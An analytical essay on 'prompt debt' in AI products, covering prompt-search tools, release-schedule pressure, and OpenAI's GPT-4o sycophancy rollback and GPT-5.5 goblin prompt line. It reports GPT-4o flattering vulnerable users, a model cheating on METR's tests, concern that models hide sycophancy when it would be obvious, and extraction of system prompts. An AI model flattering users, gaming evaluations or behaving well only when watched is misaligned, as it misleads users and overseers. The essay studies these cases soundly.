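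Quick fixes can accumulate as debt, but the evidence does not show that this is common. OpenAI's plan to withdraw GPT-4o from its API in January 2027 will test the claim, because every company still using the model there will have to move its prompts to another model, whether or not it is ready.

### Searching for a prompt instead of writing one

Breunig proposes that developers define what they want with measurements and let a program write the prompt. The measurements are evaluations much like the ones Amanda Askell recommends writing before a prompt. Breunig goes further, because once a program can score candidate prompts, developers no longer have to write them. He names two systems that do this, DSPy and GEPA.

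To use such a system, the furniture shop's developers briefly describe the task, collect perhaps 200 customer messages with correct answers, write a rule for scoring replies, and set 50 of the messages aside. The program uses a language model to generate several prompts, tests each one on the other 150 messages, and keeps those with the best scores. It then generates variations on those prompts and repeats the process until the scores stop rising. The developers then test the best prompt on the 50 messages they set aside, to check that it doesn't work only on the messages used in the search.

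The resulting prompt may be as odd as any that a person would write, and just as closely fitted to one model, but nobody has to understand or preserve it. When the shop changes models, it reruns the search with the same messages, which Breunig says cuts the evaluation of a new model from weeks to hours. He also recommends breaking a large task into smaller steps and moving simple rules into ordinary code. For example, the shop's software could use the purchase date to check whether a customer is still within 30 days, and the developers could then delete the line about the refund period. In *The State of Context Engineering* (2026), Breunig describes a general shift of work from prompts to conventional programs.

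Breunig has a commercial interest in this advice because he helps maintain DSPy and cofounded Cmpnd, a startup focused on it. The advice may still be good, but few teams had taken it when Pan and colleagues studied them in 2025. People wrote the prompts for 79 per cent of the deployed agents in the survey, sometimes with a model's help, and only 9 per cent used a program that searches for prompts. One of the 20 teams interviewed had tried such a program. The teams said they preferred methods they could control and understand. Breunig concedes that any framework like DSPy reduces developers' flexibility somewhat.

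A larger obstacle is that the search needs a good set of tests, which can take a lot of work to build. Three-quarters of the teams interviewed had no set of test questions and expected answers. Some teams in regulated fields had needed months to collect and label examples because no public data existed. An AI agent's mistakes in insurance may come to light only when the company loses money or a patient's approval arrives late. Such a team would need months of preparation before the few hours that Breunig promises. The search also preserves only the behavior that the tests cover, so a rare fault that a handwritten line used to prevent may return unnoticed.

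### When a new model makes old lines unnecessary

Financial debt remains until somebody pays it, but a prompt line written to correct a model's bad habit becomes unnecessary when a new model lacks that habit, and developers can then clear the debt by deleting the line. Breunig's own observations support this reply. He has followed the published versions of Claude Code's prompt, and he told O'Reilly's audience that it gets shorter after each new model and then grows again. He attributed this to later training, which was also his explanation for Claude 4's missing hotfixes. If he is right, the debt rises and falls with each release instead of mounting up, and Anthropic cleared a large amount of it by deleting most of that prompt for its Claude 5 models.

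But unlike the furniture shop, Anthropic can choose which habits to remove from its next model. Training that suits the company's own product can even create work for its customers. Models kept requesting tools in Pi, an independent harness for programming assistants, as if they were running inside Claude Code, and Pi's developer had to tell them repeatedly that they were not. Another programmer, Steve Yegge, gave up correcting the models and made his software accept whatever names they used for its tools.

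The shop also has to find out which lines it can safely delete. Sculley and colleagues recommended removing one feature at a time and measuring the result, and the same method works for prompts. For a 40-line prompt, with 50 test questions and five attempts at each, the developers would need 10,250 answers, including 250 from the full prompt for comparison. At a cent each, the answers would cost about $100.

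But the method can mislead when a prompt repeats itself, as debt-laden prompts do. If a rule appears six times, removing any one copy may change nothing, so a developer may conclude that all six are useless, delete them, and bring the fault back. It's safer to start the new model with a nearly empty prompt, run the tests, and restore only the lines that fix a failure. A team with good tests can do this in a day or two, but a team without them has to guess which lines matter and will probably keep them all.

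Whether prompt debt accumulates or clears on its own therefore depends on how long lines last and what happens when developers remove them, and nobody has published data on this for a large number of products. The only line whose lifetime outsiders can trace fairly well is the sentence about Donald Trump in Claude's prompt, which lasted at least eleven months. The histories that Tafreshipour and colleagues collected could supply many more lifetimes, because they record successive versions of each prompt. A researcher could find when each line was added and removed, then apply the survival analysis that Selvanayagam and colleagues used for comments.

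If new models clear the debt, projects should remove prompt lines mostly in the weeks after they change models, and their test scores should then hold steady. If Breunig is right, most lines should remain through several model changes, projects with longer prompts should take longer to upgrade, and each new line should break more of the old behaviour than the last. A researcher would also need to test the surviving lines on the current model, since an old line that still prevents a fault is not debt. Open-source projects could provide the dates of these changes, but few have the tests, and the companies that have both seldom publish their prompts.

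## The view that release schedules are the underlying fault

The furniture shop's developers added the refund line on a Wednesday because a sale began that Friday. People who blame release schedules think the choice of fix is a symptom of the schedule. They expect the same developers to use another quick fix if they have the same manager and another tight deadline, so they think the company should change how it times and rewards the work. The best support for this view comes from research on software firms, factories and hospitals, much of it from the early 2000s, which explains how capable people come to patch faults repeatedly without removing the cause.

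### Missed dates are visible and defects are not

*The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001), by Robert Austin of Harvard Business School, examines why developers cut corners. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes one of his examples. A team installing software in a new factory was running late, so it took a shortcut that it knew would eventually crash the system, but not until the team's role had become less obvious. The team met its deadline, but the software failed a few months later, as the developers had expected, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

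Austin modelled the decision as a game between two developers with the same manager. Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021) describe the game in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*. Each developer has some chance of getting an impossible deadline. A developer who gets one can either report the delay or take a shortcut that the manager cannot detect. Reporting a delay damages a developer's career only if the colleague appears to be on time. A shortcut damages the company's reputation, which hurts both developers equally.

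Suppose that a developer loses 10 points for looking worse than a colleague, and that each loses 4 points if one of them takes a shortcut and 6 if both do. One deadline in five is impossible to meet. If the colleague reports delays honestly, a late developer who does the same has an 80 per cent chance of being the only one late, so the expected loss is 8 points. The developer would lose only 4 by taking a shortcut, and so takes it. If the colleague hides delays, a developer who reports one can expect to lose even more, because the colleague always appears to be on time. The table shows a late developer's expected losses at the start and after four separate changes.

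| Situation | Colleague honest: report | Colleague honest: shortcut | Colleague hides delays: report | Colleague hides delays: shortcut | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 4 | 10.8 | 4.4 | Shortcut |
| Only 5% of deadlines impossible | 9.5 | 4 | 10.2 | 4.1 | Shortcut |
| 70% of deadlines impossible | 3 | 4 | 12.8 | 5.4 | Same as the colleague |
| Looking worse costs 3, not 10 | 2.4 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.4 | Report |
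| Manager traces shortcuts and charges 7 | 8 | 11 | 10.8 | 11.4 | Report |

Managers usually respond to shortcuts by adding slack to the schedule. In this example, slack reduces shortcuts from one task in five to one in twenty, but a developer who still gets an impossible deadline has more reason than before to hide it, since hardly anyone else is late. Austin instead advised managers to plan with realistic estimates but give developers aggressive deadlines, because being late carries little stigma when most people miss their dates. With these numbers, developers start to do better by being honest when 60 per cent of deadlines are impossible (1 minus 4/10, the loss from one shortcut divided by the loss from looking worse).

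The table also shows a weakness in that advice, since impossible deadlines make honesty worthwhile only for a developer who trusts the colleague to be honest too. Reducing the penalty for lateness, or tracing shortcuts to whoever took them, makes honesty worthwhile with or without that trust.

Basten and colleagues tested the model on German students, with penalties that put the threshold at 50 per cent. In the first experiment, 48 students made the choice for money without doing any programming. They took the shortcut in 75 per cent of impossible cases when 40 per cent of deadlines were impossible, but in only 21 per cent when 90 per cent were. In the second experiment, 124 students wrote small web pages, and the same change reduced shortcuts from 58 to 40 per cent of impossible cases.

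Basten and colleagues read this as qualified support for Austin. But raising the share of impossible deadlines also gives developers more occasions to take shortcuts. Shortcuts fell from 30 per cent to 19 per cent of all tasks in the first experiment and rose from 26 per cent to 36 per cent in the second, where the students did real work. A manager who got the second result would have worse software even though the developers were more honest. Basten and colleagues also doubt that the model fits teams whose members talk constantly, because in the model neither developer knows whether the other's deadline is realistic.

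A line in a system prompt can easily be this kind of shortcut. The assistant behaves well in a demonstration, but the manager cannot tell whether the fault is gone or only rarer. The line is at least easier to trace than a shortcut in code, because a manager can read the prompt.

### Repairs take time away from prevention

Austin's developers know they are doing poor work, but Repenning and Sterman (2001) describe how a team can get into trouble without anyone hiding anything at first. Their paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, semiconductors and telecommunications.

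A team's output depends on how many hours it works and how good its methods are. Improving the methods takes months for a simple machine and sometimes years for product development. Neglecting them also takes a while to cause harm, so a team that is behind can skip maintenance and training and immediately get more done. Later its methods deteriorate, it falls further behind, and it skips even more maintenance and training. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

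Suppose an AI product team has 100 hours a week. It patches 15 faults a week at four hours each and spends the other 40 hours on tests and lasting repairs, just enough to keep faults from increasing. Every ten hours the team cuts from this preventive work adds one fault to each later week. In the week before a launch, the team moves 20 of the 40 hours to a new feature. The next week it has 17 faults, which take 68 hours and leave 32 for prevention, so the number of faults rises again. By the sixth week after the launch, patching alone would take more than 100 hours.

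The team could have recovered with much less work at the start. If extra preventive work lowers the fault rate as fast as neglect raises it, the team could have brought the rate back to 15 with 28 borrowed hours in the first week after the launch. By the fifth week, it would have needed about 108 hours.

Managers often misread the effects of pressure. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, managers press each employee for six more hours of productive work a week. The employees find two hours by cutting breaks and the other four by cutting training and improvement. The managers see six more hours of output and conclude that people had been slacking. When output later falls, they apply more pressure. Engineers at one company called the weekly progress meeting the "liars club" because everyone hid defects, hoping somebody else would have to admit to one first.

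Promotions make this worse, since companies reward people who rescue failing projects. A developer who stops a public embarrassment overnight with one prompt line is easier to notice and praise than one whose test prevented another.

Case studies and simulations can show how the trap works, but not how common it is among companies. The account also holds only if preventive work is worth the time it takes. If the next model will remove a fault anyway, as seems to have happened with Claude's errors in counting letters, a team may do better to patch it and wait.

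### Workarounds leave the cause unreported

A company can't remove a cause it doesn't know about. For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and saw 194 failures. They classed 166 of these as problems, such as a missing medicine or broken equipment, and 28 as errors. For 93 per cent of the problems, the nurse got what the patient needed and did nothing more about the problem.

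A nurse on the night shift ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit, including several sets for her colleagues. Her patients had clean beds, but the other unit now had less linen, and whoever had sent too little never found out. Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift coping with failures like this.

The nurses were not careless. Nine out of ten of those the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed late without pay, for an average of 45 minutes. They had almost no spare time, their profession valued self-reliance, and most of those interviewed believed their manager expected them to cope alone. Many also found it satisfying to solve a problem themselves. Tucker and Edmondson had mostly chosen hospitals known for excellent nursing, so bad hospitals probably don't explain the pattern.

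Companies that rent an AI model are in a similar position. If the model has a habit that annoys the furniture shop's customers, the shop's developers add a line to their own prompt. Hundreds of other companies may do the same without telling the laboratory. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) cites a similar case inside one telecommunications company, where at least 12 teams applied the same cheap patch to the same technical problem because each was protecting its budget and none would pay for a company-wide solution.

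Tucker and Edmondson accept the patch, because the patient needs the linen tonight. But they want the nurse to tell her manager and the supply department afterward, and they want managers on the ward often enough to hear about such problems. The equivalent for a prompt line would be a same-day report to whoever maintains the help pages or trains the model. The report might take ten minutes, but a developer with a launch on Friday may feel unable to spare the time.

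### When time pressure helps

Kuutila and colleagues reviewed 102 papers on time pressure in software development. Of the studies that measured efficiency, seven found that pressure improved it, two found that pressure helped up to a point and then did harm, and two found that pressure reduced efficiency. Nine papers found that pressure lowered quality. Three found the opposite, but two of those results could easily have been due to chance. They concluded that small to medium amounts of pressure make development more efficient, but that pressure generally lowers quality, probably because people spend less time on the work.

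In one experiment, testers under time pressure each found fewer defects than testers with plenty of time, but more per hour. The researchers calculated that several hurried testers working separately could find 71 per cent more defects for the same total effort, although someone would have to remove the duplicates. A laboratory with only a week for testing might therefore do better to add testers than to delay the launch, at least for faults that a person can find in a few hours.

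A telecommunications company attributed 40 per cent of its defects to time pressure, but the share varied by type of defect. It was 70 per cent for faulty or inefficient algorithms and 17 per cent for missing or wrong functions.

Some remedies don't change the release date. A large software company added buffer periods between phases of development. During these periods, teams stopped coding and had no assigned tasks, so they used the time to review the project and deal with surprises. They met their release dates more reliably than before. In a survey of project teams, pressure helped up to a point and then hurt, but it did not hurt teams whose leaders paced and coordinated the work well. These results suggest that poor planning causes some of the harm people blame on deadlines.

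The 2019 review predates products built on today's language models. Newer research on AI and time pressure mostly concerns people who use AI tools at work. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025), 37 per cent of product managers without a team said they had too little time to experiment with AI, and 55 per cent of those with a team said their team had too little time. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025) describes something close to the capability trap. Developers needed time to become good at using AI tools, but went back to familiar methods because of pressure for immediate gains.

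Of the three studies, *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) has the setting most like a launch. It studied four teams at hackathons, which are short programming contests, and found that time pressure and limited knowledge restricted how well participants could check the AI's output. Four contest teams are weak evidence about a company. None of the three studies examined whether a release date had led anyone to choose a quick fix.

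### Reports of shortened testing

More direct evidence about AI laboratories comes from people who test their models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it allowed for safety testing. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the new o3 model had days. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) attributes the report to eight sources, all OpenAI staff or outside testers. It adds that GPT-4's testers discovered some worrying capabilities only after two months, so a week of testing by the same methods would have missed them.

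The eight people knew how long they had been given, but an outside tester would not have known what else OpenAI was running internally, and even employees may have had only a partial view. A former employee told the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell who was working on what. The sources said the change came about because OpenAI wanted to keep up with competitors. That is plausible, but only the people who set the dates would know for certain.

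METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received a non-final version of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR described its o3 evaluation as "conducted in a relatively short time" and thought more effort might have drawn better performance from the model.

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that "some testers" had much less time than before, sometimes days instead of weeks. Axios did not say how many testers, who they were, or which laboratories they meant. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said in the article that outside testers depend on companies' voluntary cooperation and have to stay on good terms with them. Testers might therefore keep quiet about short deadlines, but their professional interest in longer evaluations could also lead them to exaggerate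 the problem.

The testers faced other difficulties besides a lack of time. They often shared a connection that had a usage cap, so they could not run large tests in the days they had. METR (2026) had deeper access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final version and the model's unedited reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. The model also cheated on the tests so often that the result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating, a problem that a longer deadline alone would not have solved.

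These reports are good evidence that some testers had less time, but they contain little about quick fixes. The testers were mostly looking for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, while a prompt instruction about refunds or flattery addresses a different kind of fault. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI launched later in April 2025, despite some expert testers' unease, is a closer case. It is reasonable to expect less testing to leave more faults to patch after launch, but nobody quoted in these reports said that it had.

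### The case for faster testing and smaller releases

OpenAI responds that testing needs less time than it used to. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the Financial Times story, says the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI said it had built automated evaluations to keep up with this "faster cadence", and that experts still did deeper studies to check that these measured the right things. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A spokesperson told Obsolete that its practices were still "really rigorous".

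This is partly convincing. A computer can repeat thousands of old questions overnight, and a modest update to a well-tested model shouldn't need six months. The comparison with GPT-4 is somewhat unfair because GPT-4 was a new generation of model. But an automated test checks for faults that somebody has already thought of, and presumably nobody had thought to test for the worrying capabilities that took two months to find in GPT-4.

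A laboratory can also begin testing before the model is finished. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5. This gives testers more time, but the version they test is not the one users get. A former OpenAI employee had criticised this practice in the Financial Times, and the company replied that the versions were nearly identical. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wants outside tests during training because a capable model could already do harm inside the laboratory.

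The other defence of frequent releases is that real use reveals faults that laboratory tests can easily miss. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 2,000 conversations has about a 2 per cent chance of including it. If the company releases the model to a small share of users who hold a million conversations, the fault should appear about ten times. Small releases also make the cause of a fault easier to find, because fewer things have changed, and a rollback undoes less.

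TechCrunch quoted METR as saying that testing before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", which supports this argument to some extent. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI found many of the model's faults through "deployment simulation", which uses samples of real material. This also lends the argument some support, because it suggests that a laboratory can find some of these faults before users encounter them.

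The argument has limits. Ten bad conversations in a million are useful only if somebody recognises them, and users may not complain about an answer that is pleasant and wrong. A fault that develops over months of use won't show up in a two-week trial. Releasing in small steps is also a poor way to discover a dangerous ability, since one user may be enough to cause serious harm.

Competition makes it harder for a company to slow down alone. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But OpenAI promises to confirm first that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and to announce the change.

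Some quick fixes would also be needed under any schedule, since a company that releases in small steps will discover many faults after they have already affected users. The schedule has more influence over whether the company then corrects the cause. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly ten weeks apart. That seems long enough to correct the training behind a patched fault before the next update, if the company gives someone time to do it.

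## Did deadlines cause the documented workarounds?

OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two faults that it contained by changing a system prompt: ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 and GPT-5.5's goblins a year later. These accounts offer a way to test whether release schedules are to blame. If a deadline caused a workaround, a later release date should have made it unnecessary. More time would have made little difference if OpenAI could not measure the fault, or if it had a warning but trusted another measure more.

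### How an update made ChatGPT flatter its users

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users immediately complained of its absurd praise. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the worst examples, including a reply that congratulated a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model seeks the user's approval at the expense of honest or useful answers.

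The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose, using invented figures, that the main signal scores a candid answer 3 points above a flattering one, and each of three new signals scores the flattering answer 1.2 points higher. If engineers add one new signal, the candid answer still scores 1.8 points higher overall, and training still encourages candour. If they add all three, the flattering answer scores 0.6 points higher, and training makes flattery more likely.

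### The tests that OpenAI trusted

OpenAI also tested the combined model before launch, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. To choose which version to release, engineers made many candidates and A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Staff came to call the winning version HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

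The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep a conversation going, and it validated users in over-the-top language. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers found the behaviour "slightly off", but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Yet three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if nobody copied the complaint from Slack into a formal test report, but they give very different impressions of how clear the warning was.

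OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no evaluation for it. Anthropic had developed one in 2022. ChatGPT had been available for more than two years by April 2025, so the date of one update can't explain why the test was missing. A company always busy with its next release might never build such a test, as Repenning and Sterman's capability trap would predict, but OpenAI did not give that as the reason.

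OpenAI had good scores and a favourable A/B test, but some experts were uneasy. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Another month of the same tests probably wouldn't have changed the decision. The experts had already given their opinion, and a longer A/B test would only have made OpenAI surer that people liked HH. If the furniture shop compared two assistants by customers' ratings, it might pick the one that praised every sofa, however long the trial lasted. Extra time helps only when the tests can detect the fault. Anthropic tested its length limit for Claude Code for weeks, and the limit still failed.

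OpenAI had also relied on users' approval long before this update. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) trace this reliance to the first version of GPT-4o, released in May 2024. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

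Early versions that OpenAI trained heavily in this way barely improved on the company's tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous models. Engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some colleagues had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. One person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that the resulting rise in daily users was a "'wow' bump".

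This is good evidence that OpenAI preferred one measure over another, but it does not rule out a deadline. A deadline can encourage that preference, since a manager who wants to launch on Friday has a reason to believe the favourable test. OpenAI was under commercial pressure, and the Financial Times had reported shortened safety testing that same month. Georgetown Law concludes that OpenAI released the update prematurely, but its evidence is mainly the missing sycophancy test and the testers' unease. People in no hurry could have made the same decision if they trusted the A/B test. OpenAI also expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not proactively announce it, so there was probably no public date to meet.

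In December 2025, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.2 after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken its models on LM Arena. Some employees asked to postpone the release so that they could improve the model, and executives overruled them, according to Schechner and colleagues. This is evidence of time pressure, and nobody has reported a similar request before the GPT-4o launch. But the Journal article does not connect GPT-5.2 with any workaround, so it is not evidence that a deadline caused one.

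### The prompt change and the rollback

OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and concluded on Sunday that the update had failed. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began the rollback, which took about 24 hours. Time was short by then because hundreds of millions of people were using a faulty product. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times he remembered thinking "We need to solve it frickin' quickly." A relaxed launch schedule would not have removed that urgency once the update was out.

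Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, described the prompt change differently, writing at the time that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. If the original prompt caused the behavior, replacing it was a repair rather than a workaround.

Willison's *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* reproduced both prompts, which a hacker known as Pliny had extracted. The earlier prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "Try to match the user's vibe". The new one included instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". This change seemed to support McLaughlin. But Willison later added that, according to OpenAI, the "vibe" phrase had not caused the fault and the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback. Other observers said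 the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer.

An old phrase in the prompt cannot by itself explain a sudden change in behaviour, but it may have made matters worse if training had left the new model more likely to flatter users and the prompt also instructed it to imitate them. OpenAI could have checked this by testing the old and new models with both the old and new prompts. If the new model flattered users only with the old prompt, the combination of training and prompt caused the fault. If it flattered them about equally with either prompt, training alone was enough to cause the fault and the prompt change did little to fix it. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes such a comparison or any figure for how much the Sunday-night change helped.

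Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman (2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*) that instructing a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to avoid sycophancy "when it'll be obvious".

The rollback was also incomplete. It returned users to a version from late March that staff called GG. OpenAI described this version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was also sycophantic. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written had this fault. The company kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI again favored some measures over others, and a later deadline would not have removed the conflict between them. It released a less flattering default model, GPT-5, in August, more than three months later.

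### The reforms OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter explanation, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to use both training and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery. So within days of withdrawing the update, OpenAI was planning to follow the prompt change with a correction to training.

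In its fuller account of 2 May, the company promised changes to its release process. It would let problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was experts' opinions. It would add sycophancy to its release evaluations, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It would also announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

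None of these promises gives testers more time or makes launch dates easier to move. This suggests OpenAI saw the failure as one of measurement and judgement, although companies rarely like to blame their own deadlines in public.

Outsiders have had trouble checking whether the reforms took effect. According to Georgetown Law, by late July 2025 OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification. The company has since said it adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. In October it also said that changes to GPT-5 had led to 65 per cent fewer answers that did not fully follow its mental health guidelines.

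But the preference for popular answers persisted. In the same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. In December Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said it should, for example, be at the top of LM Arena. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances such feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

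The growth target had a deadline. If it led a team to release a flattering model, the causes would be both a lack of time and a preference for a metric, and delaying one launch by a month would fix neither. There is no evidence that OpenAI had a similar target for April.

### How the goblins spread

ChatGPT's mentions of goblins did far less damage, but OpenAI documented their cause more fully. The reward signal that caused them scored how well answers suited ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness. OpenAI compared the scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of answers to the same problems that didn't. The answers with these words scored higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited. That figure shows how widespread the bias was but not how strong, and OpenAI did not publish how much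 the words raised an answer's score.

Answers from ChatGPT's Nerdy personality made up 2.5 per cent of all its answers but contained 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. They had about 78 times as many mentions per answer as the rest of ChatGPT's answers. Some users without the Nerdy personality had presumably asked about fantasy games, so the remaining third of the mentions does not alone prove that the habit had spread.

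OpenAI found better evidence by tracking the model during training. As mentions of creatures increased in answers with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. For example, if they tripled from 3 to 9 per cent of answers with the prompt, they might also triple from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent without it. The reward applied only to Nerdy answers, but training on it changed weights the model uses for every answer.

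Developers may then strengthen the habit by reusing answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples in another round of training. Once high-scoring answers mentioned goblins, these examples could train a model to mention them even when nobody had asked it to be playful. OpenAI found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

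### Why GPT-5.5 got a prompt line

OpenAI had an early sign of the problem. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include such words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but the increases did not look especially alarming, and OpenAI did not trace the cause. It investigated again when both words became more common in GPT-5.4.

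OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause of the goblin references. Employees noticed them as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, and the company added a line to its prompt telling the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that people found the line after GPT-5.5's release in April.

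About five months passed between the first count of goblin mentions and the release of GPT-5.5, which might have been enough time to correct the training if somebody had looked for the cause in November. OpenAI had no evaluation that would have caught the habit, and no existing test score had fallen. Ignoring a few mentions was reasonable when the company had more serious faults to investigate. But models take a long time to train, so once GPT-5.5's training was under way, adding a line to the prompt was the obvious remedy.

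A deadline could still have influenced the last step. The faulty reward and the example answers were part of post-training, so another round aimed at creature words might have taken only days or weeks. OpenAI does not say whether it considered one. If staff wanted that round but had to drop it because GPT-5.5 was due in April, the schedule determined the choice of fix. A later date would have changed nothing if they thought goblins were too trivial to justify the cost and the risk of side effects.

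The second explanation seems more likely to me for a harmless habit, but the first is possible. *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem*, in The Indian Express, describes a race at the time between OpenAI and Anthropic to sell programming tools to businesses. This competition makes a fixed launch date plausible, but it doesn't show that there was one.

The prompt line also covered only some of the model's users. LM Arena's own prompt had no such line, and Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that GPT-5.5 still produced more of these words on the site. Another round of post-training would have covered those users too, so choosing a prompt line had a drawback, though a small one in this case.

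OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instructions about goblins, for users who wanted to "let the creatures run free". Anyone with access to that version of Codex could use the command to test the workaround, by running the same tasks with and without the instructions and counting how often goblins are mentioned. Finding out whether a deadline led OpenAI to choose the workaround would require the company's internal records.

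### Records that would settle the cause

Georgetown Law lists questions that OpenAI has not answered about the GPT-4o update, such as who approved it, what score it had to reach, and which internal reports mentioned sycophancy. The answers would show how much the company knew. To find out whether a deadline mattered, an investigator would also need the planned release date and any discussion of moving it. The table lists the most useful records for both cases.

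| Record | Evidence of a deadline | Evidence of another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Release plan for the GPT-4o update | Managers had a fixed date and refused to move it | Managers had no fixed date or could easily have moved it |
| Messages about the GPT-4o launch decision | Someone proposed waiting, and others objected to the delay | Staff argued only about whether to trust the experts or the A/B test |
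| Slack channel on sycophancy | Testers asked for more time to investigate | Testers gave a clear warning, and managers preferred the users' ratings |
| Plan and results of the GPT-4o A/B test | OpenAI ended the test early to meet a date | The test ran for as long as planned |
| Notes on the goblin count of November 2025 | Staff wanted to trace the cause but had to work on the next release | Staff thought the habit too minor to trace |
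| Discussion of further post-training for GPT-5.5 | Staff wanted another round but had no time before launch | Staff thought another round was not worth the cost or risk |

Nearly every product has a planned release date, so the date alone doesn't prove that anyone would have acted differently without it. The messages about each decision would be more useful. An investigator would need to find people who wanted to wait, or to make a more lasting repair, but gave up because of the date.

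Some GPT-4o records may become public through the courts, because families of ChatGPT users have sued OpenAI over suicides and delusions they attribute to the chatbot. Nobody has a similar reason to sue over the goblins, so the discussion of GPT-5.5's training will probably stay private unless OpenAI publishes it.

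## How well do system-prompt fixes hold?

A prompt-level fix works only if the model obeys the new instruction. Amanda Askell guessed that Claude would ignore a firmly worded instruction a couple of per cent of the time. Researchers have since measured obedience in controlled tests, and their results range from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Much of the difference comes from the kind of rule they tested and how many rules the model had to follow at once.

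### Why a model obeys its system prompt

A model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one long sequence of tokens, usually with markers that show where each begins. Its maker trains it on conversations in which the two conflict, and rewards answers that follow the system prompt. The model learns a tendency to favour the system prompt, but nothing in the software enforces this. The tendency can fail by accident or because a user deliberately tries to defeat it. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) note that people often compare the system prompt's priority to privileges on a computer. Unlike a model, however, an operating system blocks an ordinary user from an administrator's files every time.

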